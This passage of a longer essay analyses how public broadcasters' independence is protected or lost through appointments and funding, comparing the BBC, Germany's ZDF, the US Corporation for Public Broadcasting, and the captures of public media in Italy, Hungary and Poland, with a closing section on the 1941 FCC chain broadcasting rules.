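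During the 1926 General Strike, Reith preserved the BBC's independence partly by not defying the government. That may have been the best he could do, since the government had not yet approved the new corporation and could have taken over the old company that week. By the Suez crisis of 1956, the BBC was secure enough to broadcast the opposition leader's attack on the invasion despite heavy government pressure. The Charter's provisions on independence had changed little in between, so most of this added security came from habit and reputation.

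### The hold ministers still have

Under the present Charter, which began in 2017, the government runs the appointment process for five of the ten non-executive members of the BBC's board, including the chair, according to *Britain's Story* (2025), the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's consultation paper on the next Charter. The board chooses the other five, as well as the director-general, who runs the BBC. The chair can have great influence over the BBC. Marmaduke Hussey, whom Margaret Thatcher's government made chairman in 1986, forced out the director-general, Alasdair Milne, within months. Richard Sharp, whom Boris Johnson's government chose as chairman, resigned in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had failed to declare his part in an offer of financial help to Johnson.

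Ofcom now judges whether the BBC has fulfilled its mission and rules on complaints that the BBC has not resolved, while the National Audit Office examines the BBC's accounts. Until 2017 the BBC's own governing body did most of this, so it had to both defend the corporation and discipline it.

Ministers influence the BBC most through its funding. Households must buy a licence if they watch live television on any channel or use the BBC's streaming service. Ministers set the price, usually for several years after private talks with the BBC. In 2010 they froze the fee for six years and made the BBC pay for the World Service, which the Foreign Office had funded until then. In 2015, the year before the old Charter was due to end, the BBC accepted the cost of free licences for people over 75, which was in effect a welfare benefit. In 2022 ministers froze the fee for two more years as inflation passed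 10 percent.

Freezing the licence fee cuts the BBC's income in real terms without anyone voting for a cut. At a steady 3 percent inflation, a fee frozen for five years loses nearly 14 percent of its value. According to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, licence-fee income fell by more than 30 percent in real terms in a decade.

It is hard to show that any of this changed a programme. BBC journalists have embarrassed every recent government that set the BBC's income. But managers about to negotiate a funding settlement have a reason to avoid angering the government, and listeners can't tell which stories, if any, those managers discouraged.

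### The Charter that ends in 2027

The Charter also expires at midnight on December 31, 2027, and the BBC will then cease to exist unless a new one replaces it. In its paper, the department acknowledges that an end date may invite political interference, but rules out putting the BBC on a statutory footing. It proposes to review how long the Charter lasts and the government's role in appointments. In *A blueprint for permanent decline*, Chivers (2026) considers this much too timid. He argues that ministers' direct control over appointments, the fee and the Charter calls for radical change. He says Lisa Nandy, now the culture secretary, argued for such change in 2020.

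The public consultation closed in March 2026. The department's *Review of the BBC Royal Charter 2025 to 2027* (2025) promised a white paper (a statement of the government's chosen policy) in 2026, followed by a draft Charter for Parliament to debate before the current one expires. UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) reports that in October a committee of MPs called for an end to political appointments to the board.

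The debate over money has drawn attention away from the debate over appointments. Broadcast television reached 92 percent of people in Britain each week in 2015 and 54 percent in 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Time for a "bold, confident and unapologetic" approach* (2026). A household that watches only Netflix films on demand needs no licence, so fewer people are paying. The Sunday Times reported in late November that the government might make subscribers to Netflix and similar services pay the £180 fee from 2028, with YouTube and TikTok exempt. The research firm Ampere Analysis estimates that this could bring in an additional £1.6 billion each year, according to Priestley's *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion* (2026).

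Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs on November 30 that "we haven't made a decision", Hibbs (2026) reports in *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*. More than 600,000 people had by then signed a petition against the idea. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, asked why people who prefer to spend their money on Netflix should have to pay for the BBC. Burnham answered that everyone benefits from the BBC to some degree, including people who never watch it. That argument justifies a tax much more easily than a fee for watching television.

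### Germany: making the state keep its distance

Hitler inherited a radio system that his predecessors had just centralised, so after 1945 the Western Allies set out to build one that no chancellor could quickly take over. In their zone, the British set up Nordwestdeutscher Rundfunk (NWDR), modelled on the BBC and headed by Hugh Greene, who later ran the BBC. The Americans set up a separate station in each state of their zone. Neither the state nor shareholders owned these stations. Councils drawn from social groups such as churches, unions and universities would supervise them.

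Politicians joined the councils almost at once. NWDR's first administrative council, which was supposed to represent society, consisted of four Social Democratic and three Christian Democratic politicians, according to Jäckel's short history of Germany's broadcasting cases, *Eine kleine Geschichte der Rundfunkjustiz* (2026). Konrad Adenauer, a Christian Democrat and West Germany's first chancellor, complained in 1950 that the British had tried to put public opinion in the hands of his opponents.

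In 1960 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer of West Germany founded a second television channel, Deutschland-Fernsehen GmbH, which was legally a private company but owned by the federal government. Hamburg, which the Social Democrats governed, sued in the Federal Constitutional Court. On February 28, 1961 the court stopped the channel before it had broadcast anything. The judges held that the states were responsible for programmes, and that the constitution's guarantee of free broadcasting did not allow the government or any single social group to control a broadcaster. They also required that all the important groups in society have a say in a broadcaster's governing bodies.

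The states then created a second channel of their own, ZDF, which went on the air on April 1, 1963. German broadcasters now had a constitutional right that they could defend in court, and have used ever since, whereas American broadcasters got their protection from a statute and a regulator's reading of it.

At ZDF, social groups and governments send members to a Television Council, which elects the director-general and most of a smaller Administrative Council. The Administrative Council oversees the budget and must approve the director-general's choice of editor-in-chief. In November 2009 it refused to let the director-general reappoint editor-in-chief Nikolaus Brender, whom conservative politicians on the council opposed. Two state governments sued over government influence in both councils, as Doerr describes in *The Federal Constitutional Court's ZDF Ruling and Its Consequences*.

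They sued because so many council members had ties to the state. About 44 percent of the Television Council and 43 percent of the Administrative Council were part of the state or close to it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a body of the Council of Europe. On the Administrative Council, that was six of the 14 members. An editor-in-chief needed three-fifths of the votes, or nine, so those six could block any candidate even if the other eight all agreed.

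The Federal Constitutional Court (2014) limited members with ties to the state to one third of each council and ruled that governments must not control the choice of the rest. ZDF's Administrative Council now has 12 members. Up to four can be state representatives, and the other eight are just enough for a three-fifths majority. The Television Council shrank from 77 members to 60 and began to meet in public.

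One judge, Andreas Paulus, dissented because he wanted members of governments off the councils altogether. The cap also can't keep out party loyalty, since a delegate from a union or a business association may vote with a party as reliably as a minister does. The ZDF council's members have long formed two informal groups, each leaning towards one of the big parties. But after the ruling, governments can no longer block an editor by themselves, even by acting together.

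### Who sets the German fee

Since 2013 every German household has paid the same broadcasting fee, whatever it watches or owns. The income was about €8.72 billion in 2025, according to *Erträge aus Rundfunkbeitrag sinken um 20 Millionen Euro* (2026). The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that politicians must not use the fee to influence programmes, and the present procedure follows from that ruling:

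1. The broadcasters report how much money they need for the next four years.
2. The KEF, a commission of 16 independent experts, checks whether the plans are economical and recommends a monthly fee.
3. The states adopt the fee in a treaty, which all 16 state parliaments have to approve.

Each state names one of the KEF's experts (Knauth 2026, *Warum Karlsruhe heute über den Rundfunkbeitrag verhandelt*). For 2025 to 2028, the KEF cut €1.275 billion from the extra money broadcasters requested and recognised total spending of €42 billion. States may depart from its figure only for verifiable reasons, such as an excessive burden on households, and not because they dislike the news coverage.

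In 2020 the KEF recommended raising the fee from €17.50 to €18.36 a month, and 15 states agreed. Saxony-Anhalt's premier withdrew the treaty from his parliament because his own Christian Democrats were about to vote it down alongside the far-right AfD. The broadcasters complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (2021), which held that the state had violated the freedom of broadcasting by failing to approve the fee. The court put the increase into force until the states agreed on a new treaty.

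Despite this apparently complete victory, several states refused the next recommendation, €18.94 from January 2025, because they wanted the broadcasters to reform and save money first. The KEF (2026) replied that nobody had given reasons it could check. It lowered its recommendation to €18.64 from 2027 because more households were paying than it had expected, but the states have not adopted that either. ARD, the association of regional broadcasters, and ZDF are back in court. The judges heard the case in June 2026 and postponed their ruling until early 2027, according to SatelliFax's *Karlsruhe verschiebt Urteil zum Rundfunkbeitrag erneut* (2026).

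By then more than two years of the four-year period will have passed at the old rate of €18.36. The missing 58 cents a month is worth roughly €275 million a year, a little over 3 percent of the fee income. A German government can therefore delay the broadcasters' money and put some financial pressure on them, but it can't freeze the fee by announcement, as British ministers did in 2010 and 2022.

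People who pay the fee have less leverage. The councils judge whether programmes are balanced, and a viewer who disagrees can complain to them. In 2025 a Bavarian woman asked the Federal Administrative Court to free her from the fee because she thought the programmes were one-sided. heise online's *Broadcasting Contribution* reports that the court refused to treat the fee as a payment owed only if the broadcasters do their job. The fee would become unconstitutional only if programmes fell grossly short of diversity and balance over a long period. This protects broadcasters from many lawsuits by annoyed viewers, but it leaves people who think the councils are too close to those they supervise with almost no recourse.

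### The United States: a tax that Congress never passed

American reformers tried from the early 1930s to win part of the airwaves for noncommercial stations but failed, as Pickard recounts in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They partly succeeded in 1952, when FCC commissioner Frieda Hennock persuaded the agency to reserve 242 television channels for education. Most of the stations that used these channels had little money. In January 1967 the Carnegie Commission on Educational Television, a privately funded study group, proposed a national corporation to support them.

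The commission wanted a tax on new television sets, starting at 2 percent of the manufacturer's price and rising to 5 percent. The proceeds would go into a trust fund for the corporation, so that it would not have to ask Congress for its budget every year. President Lyndon Johnson left the tax out of the bill he sent to Congress, and Congress never passed such a tax. The Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) with money from the ordinary federal budget.

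The president appointed the directors of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) with the Senate's consent, and no party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. The CPB passed money to local stations and producers and helped to set up the networks PBS and NPR, but it made no programmes and owned no stations. The Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 forbade federal officials to control content but also required objectivity and balance in programmes on controversial subjects. The act gave no independent body the job of judging whether programmes were balanced, and in practice Congress judged this whenever it voted on the CPB's funding.

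Within five years of the founding of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), President Richard Nixon used his veto and his appointments to its board against it. In 1971, furious that public television had hired two network journalists he regarded as enemies, he told his staff he wanted its funds cut. In June 1972 he vetoed a bill that would have given the CPB $155 million over two years. His public reason was that the corporation had become too centralised at the expense of local stations, a view some station managers shared. The CPB's president resigned, and directors Nixon had appointed moved to stop paying for most current-affairs programmes. Public television then broadcast the Watergate hearings in full, and donations rose.

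From 1975 Congress responded by approving the CPB's money two years ahead, so that a president angry about this year's programmes could not cut this year's budget. The protection lasted half a century, through several attempts to reduce the funding. In 2025 Donald Trump, who accused PBS and NPR of left-wing bias, asked Congress to rescind money it had already approved. A rescission needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. In July Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion, all of the CPB's funding for the next two years. The CPB announced in August that it would close, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it.

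PBS and NPR survived because they got most of their money from donations, sponsors and station fees. Small rural stations lost the most, since some had relied on the CPB for at least half their income.

Republicans had a serious argument that people should not have to pay for journalism they consider hostile to them. NPR's audience had moved well to the left of the country, and its defenders could not point to an independent judgement that its programmes were fair, because the 1967 act provided for none. Both sides also accuse the BBC of bias, but Ofcom can investigate the complaint and publish an answer. In the United States, without a judge whom both parties accepted, the only remedy for a complaint about balance was to vote against the whole budget.

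### How many people have to agree

A British government can in practice freeze the BBC's income on its own, because Parliament rarely blocks the regulation that sets the licence fee. A US president who wants to cut funding for public broadcasting needs the support of both houses of Congress, which he may get if his party controls both. A German state government that wants to cut ZDF's funding needs reasons that satisfy the Federal Constitutional Court, and even then the other states and the KEF have a say.

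Under the German protection, one state out of 16 can delay a fee that the other 15 accept, and voters who want a smaller public broadcaster find it very hard to get one. British voters can at least punish the minister who set the fee. Anyone who proposes a publicly funded AI assistant will have to make the same choice between shielding its funding from politics and leaving it answerable to voters. The German arrangement has the best record of the three, though it has depended on governments obeying the court, and no federal government since Adenauer's has tried hard to get around it.

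### Do public broadcasters make people better informed?

*Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (James Curran, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues, 2009) compared four countries. Denmark and Finland had strong public television, Britain mixed public and commercial channels, and the United States left television almost entirely to the market. The researchers measured how much serious news the main outlets carried in early 2007, then asked about a thousand adults in each country 28 questions about public affairs and celebrities. They found that 37 percent of Americans knew the Kyoto accords were about climate change, compared with 60 percent of the British and more than 80 percent of Danes and Finns.

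On questions about serious news, Americans with little education scored about 40 percentage points lower than well-educated ones, compared with a gap of around 14 points in Britain and Finland and none in Denmark. Curran and colleagues suggest that public channels reach people who are not looking for news by showing bulletins in the middle of the evening, between popular programmes. American networks showed theirs early and filled the rest of the evening with entertainment.

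A comparison of four countries can't establish that. Denmark differs from the United States in its schools, income distribution, newspapers and size, and any of these could narrow the gap between a graduate and someone who left school at 16. People in small countries also have more reason to follow foreign news.

Comparing viewers within one country removes the national differences, but viewers choose their channel, and that choice alone can produce a gap in their scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that people interested in politics answer eight questions in ten correctly and everyone else answers four, whatever they watch. If 70 percent of the public channel's viewers are interested in politics and only 30 percent of the commercial channel's are, the public channel's viewers will average 6.8 and the commercial channel's 5.2, even though neither channel affected what its viewers know.

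In *Auntie Knows Best?*, Stuart Soroka and colleagues (2013) used surveys from Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway and South Korea to match people who watched public news with commercial news viewers who were similar in other measured ways. Watching public news was still associated with greater knowledge of serious news overall. The advantage tended to be larger where the broadcaster had more legal independence, more of its money from public sources and a bigger audience. This is the most useful finding for anyone designing a broadcaster, though it rests on only six broadcasters. Matching also accounts only for what the surveys measured. Among people of the same age, education and declared interest in politics, the more curious may still be more likely to choose the public channel.

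*Funding Democracy* (Neff and Pickard, 2021) compared 33 countries and found that those with well-funded public media, secure sources of money and strong legal protections for independence also scored higher on an index of democratic health. Germany spent about $142 per person a year on public media and Britain about $81, while the United States spent a little over $3, even counting state and local money.

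The causation could easily run the other way, since a healthy democracy is more likely to pay for journalists who criticise its government and to leave them alone. Rich countries also score well on both measures. Money without independence can do harm, as it did in Italy, Poland and Hungary when governing parties took control of public broadcasters with large budgets.

None of these studies had a natural experiment like the one created by the hills that blocked radio signals in the 1930s. The closure of the CPB may provide one. Some American counties have lost a station that depended on federal money, while similar counties nearby have kept one that relied on donations. In a few years, researchers can compare what people in the two places know about their local government, if they can account for the fact that stations with generous donors tend to be in richer towns.

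## How public broadcasters were captured, and attempts to free them

Italy, Hungary and Poland all gave their public broadcasters legal guarantees of independence, and in all three countries politicians took control anyway. They did it mostly through laws that parliament passed in the ordinary way, and usually in this order:

1. Parliament changes who appoints the broadcaster's board.
2. The new board, or a minister, replaces the managers.
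3. The government makes the broadcaster depend on money that it can grant or withhold.
4. The managers dismiss or sideline journalists, and others resign.
5. News coverage shifts towards the government.

Viewers see only the fifth step. The first step looks like dull administrative reform, and its supporters can often point to a real fault in the old law, as they could in Italy.

### Italy: a channel for each party

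Until 1975 the Italian government controlled RAI, the public broadcaster, and the Christian Democrats led every government. In 1974 the Constitutional Court ruled that RAI's governing bodies must not mainly represent the executive and that parliament needed adequate powers over them. The next year parliament gave itself the power to appoint ten of RAI's 16 board members and left the other six to the state holding company that owned RAI.

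The court had also asked for objective and impartial programmes. Hanretty (2009), in *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, finds from the parliamentary debates that legislators preferred "pluralism". Many Communists thought objectivity was a bourgeois fiction, and the Christian Democrats valued it little more. Both parties could accept pluralism, partly because few people knew what it meant. If no journalist can be neutral, it is fairer to give each outlook its own newsroom, so the 1975 law gave each television channel its own news director and staff. The director-general then did little more than arbitrate between the newsrooms.

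The parties then shared out the newsrooms, a practice Italians call *lottizzazione*, after the division of land into building plots. The first channel went to the Christian Democrats and the second to the Socialists. In 1986 the Communists won the right to name the heads of the third channel and its news programme. Under one formula circulating at the time, each round of appointments gave the Christian Democrats six posts, the Communists three, the Socialists two, and three small parties one each. In a late-1980s poll of members of parliament, 48 percent wanted to keep the arrangement and 31 percent wanted to change it. Many journalists accepted it too, since more newsrooms meant more senior jobs.

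Lottizzazione stopped any single party from turning the whole of RAI against the others. But nobody could enforce common news standards across the channels, and the bargain ended when the corruption scandals of 1992 to 1994 destroyed most of the parties that had made it.

Parliament tried again in 1993. It cut the board to five members and had the presidents of the two chambers choose them for two-year terms. The first board, nicknamed "the professors", set out to remove party appointees and introduce impartial reporting on the British model. It had little time, and RAI was so deep in debt that it needed emergency decrees to stay in business. The professors resigned within two months of Silvio Berlusconi becoming prime minister in 1994. The reform had also relied on the custom that the two presidents came from opposing camps. That custom ended the same year, so a winning coalition could now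 choose the entire board.

### How viewers responded in 2001

Berlusconi, who also owned the main private channels, returned to power in 2001 and had to wait nine months for the old RAI board's term to end. In April 2002 he publicly accused the journalists Enzo Biagi and Michele Santoro and the comedian Daniele Luttazzi of misusing public television. None of the three appeared on RAI the following season.

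Durante and Knight (2012) found in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* that news on public television shifted to the right after the change of government. They used surveys to compare which news programmes people preferred before and after. Left-wing viewers moved from the main public channel to another that the left still controlled. Right-wing viewers became more likely to watch public channels, which were still to the left of Berlusconi's private ones.

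Both movements of viewers softened the effect of the change. In an invented example, news programmes have scores from −100 (far left) to +100 (far right). The main public programme moves from −5 to +10, while the left-run public programme stays at −25 and the private one at +20. At first, 60 percent of left-wing viewers watch the main programme and 40 percent watch the left-run one, while 40 percent of right-wing viewers watch the main programme and 60 percent watch the private one. After the main programme moves right, the two percentages swap within each group. The table shows the average slant each group sees, assuming the groups are the same size.

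| | Before | After, if nobody switches | After, with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing viewers | −13 | −4 | −11 |
| Right-wing viewers | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Everyone | −1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

The average viewer's news moves 7.5 points to the right if nobody switches channels, but only 3 points with switching. Durante and Knight likewise found that real viewers offset only part of the shift.

This is mildly reassuring about audiences, but it depended on a left-wing channel being available, which lottizzazione had accidentally provided. If a government captures every public channel at once, viewers can turn only to private ones, and people who watch out of habit may not notice that anything has changed.

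A government can also benefit from what the news leaves out. *Panem et circenses*, a later study of more than 20,000 hours of Italian television news, argues that political influence reduced political coverage during the 2011 financial crisis, when Berlusconi was again prime minister. Italy's usual check for bias, counting the minutes each party received, would have missed much of this. RAI's president in the years before the 2001 election defended its record with a rule of thirds, under which the government, the parliamentary majority and the opposition each get a third of political airtime, so the side in power gets two-thirds.

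### Hungary: a fund that held everything

Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010. Its media laws of that year created a five-member Media Council, which parliament elects by a two-thirds majority for nine-year terms. People who design independent bodies often recommend both rules, because a large majority should force the parties to agree on candidates and long terms should protect members from the government of the day. But Fidesz didn't need any other party's votes, and it filled the council with its own nominees. Their terms ran past the elections of 2014 and 2018, so a change of government at either one would not have ended them.

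Hungary's central production fund, MTVA, took over the buildings, archives, budget and most of the employees of public television, public radio and the state news agency, MTI. The president of the Media Council appointed the fund's head. The old broadcasters survived as legal shells under a foundation with equal numbers of government and opposition trustees, plus two people chosen by the Media Council. The opposition trustees had almost nothing to supervise, because the fund employed the journalists and controlled the money and studios.

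MTVA dismissed about 1,000 people in 2011. In a 2019 recording that Radio Free Europe later published, an editor told staff that the institution did not support the opposition's list in that year's European elections. Before the 2022 election, state television gave the opposition's candidate for prime minister five minutes to present his programme.

Orbán lost in April 2026 to Péter Magyar, whose party, Tisza, won a two-thirds majority of its own. According to InternetUA's *Мадяр реформує ЗМІ і ліквідує медійну імперію Орбана* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Tisza quickly proposed a bill to break up MTVA, run radio and television separately, and make MTI an independent agency again. A new public media committee would have equal numbers of government and opposition members, as well as independent journalists. The bill would also end the terms of all existing managers and put the culture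 minister in charge until open competitions filled their posts.

*Radikálna reforma v Maďarsku prešla* (ta3, 2026) reports that parliament passed the law on June 23, less than two weeks after Magyar presented it, and that the managers' terms ended on June 27. According to Oberbucher's *Wie Orbáns Medien jetzt umgebaut werden* (2026), state television then suspended its news and apologised to the public for its lies, while Fidesz supporters protested.

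The reform's weak point is its speed. Portfolio.hu's *Heteken belül megváltozhat Magyarország közmédiája* (2026) noted that Tisza had introduced the bill as a motion by individual members of parliament, and warned that it kept several loopholes that had caused trouble before. A month after the law passed, the government invited journalists, academics and civil society groups to make recommendations for the broadcasters' future managing director, according to Pester Lloyd's *Ungarn startet Expertenforum zur Reform der öffentlich-rechtlichen Medien* (2026).

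Orbán's foundation also gave the government and opposition equal seats. The new committee will matter only if it controls the money and the appointments. The more important change is that it includes independent journalists, who could outvote either side, so how they are chosen matters more than how many seats the parties have.

### Poland: law, company law and liquidation

The Law and Justice party won the Polish presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015. A law passed at the end of that year ended the terms of the public broadcasters' managers and let the treasury minister name new ones. He put Jacek Kurski, a former Law and Justice politician, in charge of Telewizja Polska (TVP), the public television company. In mid-2016 a second law moved appointments to a new National Media Council. The lower house of parliament elects three of the council's five members, so the governing party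 had a majority on it from the start.

The Polish constitution makes the National Broadcasting Council responsible for protecting freedom of speech and the public interest in broadcasting. In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament could not exclude the council from choosing the public broadcasters' leaders. Parliament never changed the law to comply.

The Society of Journalists, a professional association, counted more than 200 journalists who lost their jobs or left within about a year. From 2020 the state gave public media around 2 billion zlotys a year on top of the licence fee, which many households did not pay. In 2020 election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe concluded that TVP had acted as a tool of President Andrzej Duda's re-election campaign.

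The opposition, led by Donald Tusk, won the October 2023 election on a promise to free public media. Its coalition had a majority in parliament but could not override Duda's veto, and the Media Council's members had several years left to serve. TVP is a joint-stock company wholly owned by the state, so the new culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, bypassed Duda and the council by acting as its shareholder. On December 19 he dismissed the heads of TVP, Polish Radio and the press agency PAP and replaced their supervisory boards, which appointed new managers. The next day other stations' broadcasts replaced TVP's news channel, TVP Info. After Duda vetoed the public media's funding, Sienkiewicz put the companies into liquidation, which let him appoint liquidators to run them, though nobody intended to close them.

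The government's defenders say the ordinary rules for companies applied because the Tribunal had found the appointment system unconstitutional in 2016 and parliament had not repaired it. Warsaw prosecutors accepted this reasoning on November 17, 2026, when they dropped the main part of an inquiry into Sienkiewicz that Law and Justice politicians had requested. According to Wirtualne Media's *Zmiany władz TVP, Polskiego Radia i PAP. Prokuratura umorzyła część śledztwa* (2026), the decision is not final, and prosecutors are still examining whether TVP lost money when its channels went off the air.

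Critics answer that the statute still gave the power to the National Media Council, and that a minister cannot ignore a law because he thinks it flawed. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish group that had often criticised Law and Justice, also had serious doubts about the method. In January 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal, by then full of Law and Justice appointees, ruled that company law did not allow the method. The government does not recognise the Tribunal as a lawful court in its present form. The prosecutors do not settle the question either, because they answer to the justice minister, who has also been the prosecutor general since 2016.

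The critics have the better legal argument. The 2016 ruling faulted parliament for excluding from appointments a body that is supposed to be independent of the government, which is a weak basis for letting a member of the government make the appointments himself.

Almost three years later the companies are still in liquidation. TVP received 1.15 billion zlotys in state grants between January and early August 2026 (Wirtualne Media, *Ćwierć miliarda w wakacje. TVP znów wsparta z budżetu państwa*, 2026). The licence fee raised only 291 million for all public media in the first half of the year (Interia Biznes, *Media publiczne w likwidacji. KRRiT ujawnia, ile dostały z abonamentu*, 2026). TVP therefore depends on a ministry that also chose its current managers.

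A draft law would abolish the National Media Council, reform the National Broadcasting Council and replace the licence fee with budget funding. Rzeczpospolita's *Ustawa medialna czeka na ruch premiera. Donald Tusk zwleka* (2026), citing the radio station RMF FM, reports that Tusk blocked the draft in July, reportedly because he feared losing control of what public media broadcast. The ministry has since split it into three bills. People around Tusk fear that Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded Duda as president, will veto anything useful, and the finance ministry objects to the cost, about 25 billion zlotys over ten years.

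Katarzyna Pełczyńska-Nałęcz, a politician in Tusk's coalition, said in June that TVP was again becoming a propaganda mouthpiece for certain coalition parties. wPolityce, a site hostile to the government, reported the remark in *Ależ w koalicji kipi! Pełczyńska-Nałęcz ostro o TVP w likwidacji* (2026). She has rivalries with the larger coalition parties, but she had little to gain from helping Law and Justice. A systematic comparison of TVP's news before and after 2023 would be better evidence than one politician's judgement.

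### Which protections predict independence

Hanretty's study covers 36 public broadcasters and 266 of their chief executives. It uses a method from research on central banks, which infers independence from how often the head of the institution changes. A broadcaster's independence score is 1 minus the average of two numbers. The first is the turnover rate, or 1 divided by the average number of years a chief executive lasts. The second is the share of changes of government that led to a new chief executive within six months. If chief executives last five years on average and one in five changes of government leads to a new one within six months, both numbers are 0.2 and the broadcaster scores 0.8.

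Switzerland scored highest, at 0.96. The BBC scored 0.89, Poland's TVP 0.75 and Hungarian television 0.36. These scores predate the captures of 2010 and 2016. Hungary's broadcaster was already weak when Orbán took it over. It had had 14 directors, none of whom finished a term, and six lasted less than a year.

Legal protection and the size of the market for news both predicted the scores. Hanretty measured legal protection with an index covering who appoints the leaders, how long they serve, whether politicians can dismiss them and who sets the funding, and measured market size by newspaper circulation in 1975. Hanretty argues that countries with many newspapers developed professional rules for reporting, and that politicians gain less by interfering with journalists who follow those rules. The political distance between parties made no difference.

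Scores for legal protection in the sample ranged from 0.15 to 0.82. The study estimates that moving from the lowest score to the highest would raise a broadcaster's independence by about 0.27, slightly less than the gap between Portugal's broadcaster and Sweden's. This is a large effect from something parliament can change, but the estimate is based on only 36 cases. When the model also includes party polarisation and the partisanship of the civil service, the estimated effect of legal protection shrinks and its margin of error includes zero.

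A bigger problem with the measure is that it detects fights over a broadcaster better than settled control. RAI scored 0.81 for 1975 to 1993, the height of lottizzazione, because parties that had already agreed how to share it had no reason to sack its head after an election. Hanretty recognises that a chief executive may survive by obeying, and gives the example of Ettore Bernabei, who ran RAI from 1961 to 1974.

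Hanretty also expected boards to be less partisan when more parties had to approve them, but found the opposite. In the six countries whose boards he examined closely, members were least partisan where the government appointed them at its discretion. Part of the reason may be that parties find it easier to give each other seats than to agree on neutral people. This happened at RAI and is a risk for the new Hungarian committee. The finding does not justify letting ministers choose in other countries, because British ministers have mostly restrained themselves out of habit, and adopting the British statute would not create that habit.

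A 2006 reform in Spain gave the public broadcaster a board chosen by parliament for six-year terms, and Hanretty's model predicted a large gain in independence. The arrangement lasted until 2012, when a new conservative government changed the law by decree so that its own majority in parliament could choose the broadcaster's president.

### Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act

European Union law offers a protection that a national majority cannot repeal. The European Media Freedom Act is a regulation, so it binds member states without national legislation, and most of it has applied since August 8, 2025. Article 5 concerns public broadcasters and requires each state to ensure that:

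- they are editorially independent and provide a plurality of information impartially
- their leaders get their posts through open procedures, under criteria set in advance, for terms long enough to protect independence
- nobody dismisses those leaders early except in exceptional cases, when they no longer meet the conditions for the job, and they can challenge the decision in court
- funding is adequate and predictable and follows criteria set in advance
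- an independent body, or a mechanism free from government influence, monitors all this and publishes the results

These rules would have applied to almost every step of the Polish capture in 2016. They also make TVP's current position difficult to defend, because discretionary grants to a company in permanent liquidation are hardly predictable funding. Poland's culture ministry cites the act in support of its financing plan.

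Enforcement of the European Media Freedom Act is slow. The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state and eventually take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine the state if it ignores a judgment. The Commission began proceedings against Hungary over several parts of the act in December 2025, after Orbán's government had asked the court to annul it. This was four months before an election, and the proceedings were unlikely to change what Hungarians saw on the news by then. Voters removed Orbán's government before the EU could enforce the act.

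Article 5 protects bad managers as well as good ones. Hungary's June law removed every head of public media at once, without finding any of them individually unfit. Tisza can argue that the old institution was breaking the article every day and that the posts disappeared with the institution. But the Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 2014, when it ruled that Orbán's government could not cut short the data protection supervisor's term by reorganising the office. Dismissing managers case by case for breaching their duty of impartiality would have fitted Article 5 better, but would have taken months or years.

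### The restoration problem

A new government that inherits a captured broadcaster may be unable to free it lawfully without the cooperation of the people who captured it. In Poland, the president could veto a new law, the Media Council could refuse to replace the managers, and the Tribunal could side with both. Germany did not face this problem in 2014 because the court that corrected ZDF's councils was independent.

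If a government waits, the broadcaster keeps campaigning against it. TVP would probably have done so through the local and European elections of 2024 and the presidential election of 2025. If the government breaks the rules to act sooner, it shows its successors how to do the same. The Warsaw prosecutors' reasoning increases this risk because it allows any culture minister, acting as shareholder, to dismiss TVP's leaders until parliament closes the supposed gap in the law. That could include a Law and Justice minister after the election due in 2027.

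This gives Tusk's coalition a selfish reason to close the gap, and Nawrocki's likely veto is a poor excuse for not trying. Passing a bill would make him publicly defend a system that his own side designed. The threat of a veto explains why there is no new law, but it doesn't require the ministry to keep the companies in liquidation or to set TVP's funding itself.

Hungary had an easier choice, because Tisza could change any law. Its reform was lawful in the same sense as Fidesz's in 2010, which is a reason to judge it by how it affects the people who wrote it. If the culture minister still runs the broadcasters a year later, or only Tisza's friends win the open competitions, the reform will have repeated the first two steps of the capture. Both the Polish liquidators and the Hungarian caretakers could have been given powers that expired on a fixed date.

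Delaying new appointment rules until after the next election can make them acceptable to both sides. Neither side then knows whether it will be in government or opposition, so each has a reason to want protection for the loser. The rules could even give the opposition the first choice of chair. But the delay does nothing about propaganda in the meantime, so a government that has just won on a promise to end it will rarely agree to wait.

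## Ownership limits and the duty to carry

A government can capture a public broadcaster by taking control of one institution. Structural rules make capture harder by spreading stations among many owners or by stopping the owner of the wires from deciding alone which channels reach the public. The FCC wrote an important set of these rules in May 1941, four months after it forbade broadcasters to air editorials.

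### The chain broadcasting rules

In chain broadcasting, connected stations broadcast the same programme simultaneously, which paid for entertainment that no single station could afford. NBC ran two such networks, the Red and the Blue, and CBS ran one. At the end of 1938 the two companies controlled more than 85 percent of the country's night-time transmitting power, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co., Inc. v. United States* (1943). A third company, Mutual, had mostly weaker stations.

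The big networks' contracts made it hard for anyone to catch up. After 73 days of hearings, the FCC objected to these clauses, among others:

| Clause in the contract | What the FCC found | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| The station may not carry another network's programmes | In 1939 NBC and CBS stopped affiliates from carrying Mutual's World Series broadcasts, even in places with no other station | Banned |
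| The network may not offer a programme to another station in the area | A Buffalo station could not get a Mutual discussion programme that no Mutual affiliate there wanted | Banned, though the affiliate may have first call |
| The contract binds the station for five years | The contract outlasted the station's own licence | Two years at most |
| The network may claim the station's time at 28 days' notice | CBS could claim the whole day, so local programmes had no secure slot | 56 days' notice, and no more than three hours in each of four parts of the day |

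The FCC licensed stations but not networks, so it enforced its network rules by refusing a licence to any station with a network contract that broke them. Another rule denied licences to the affiliates of a company that ran two overlapping networks at once, as NBC did. The FCC suspended that rule in October 1941.

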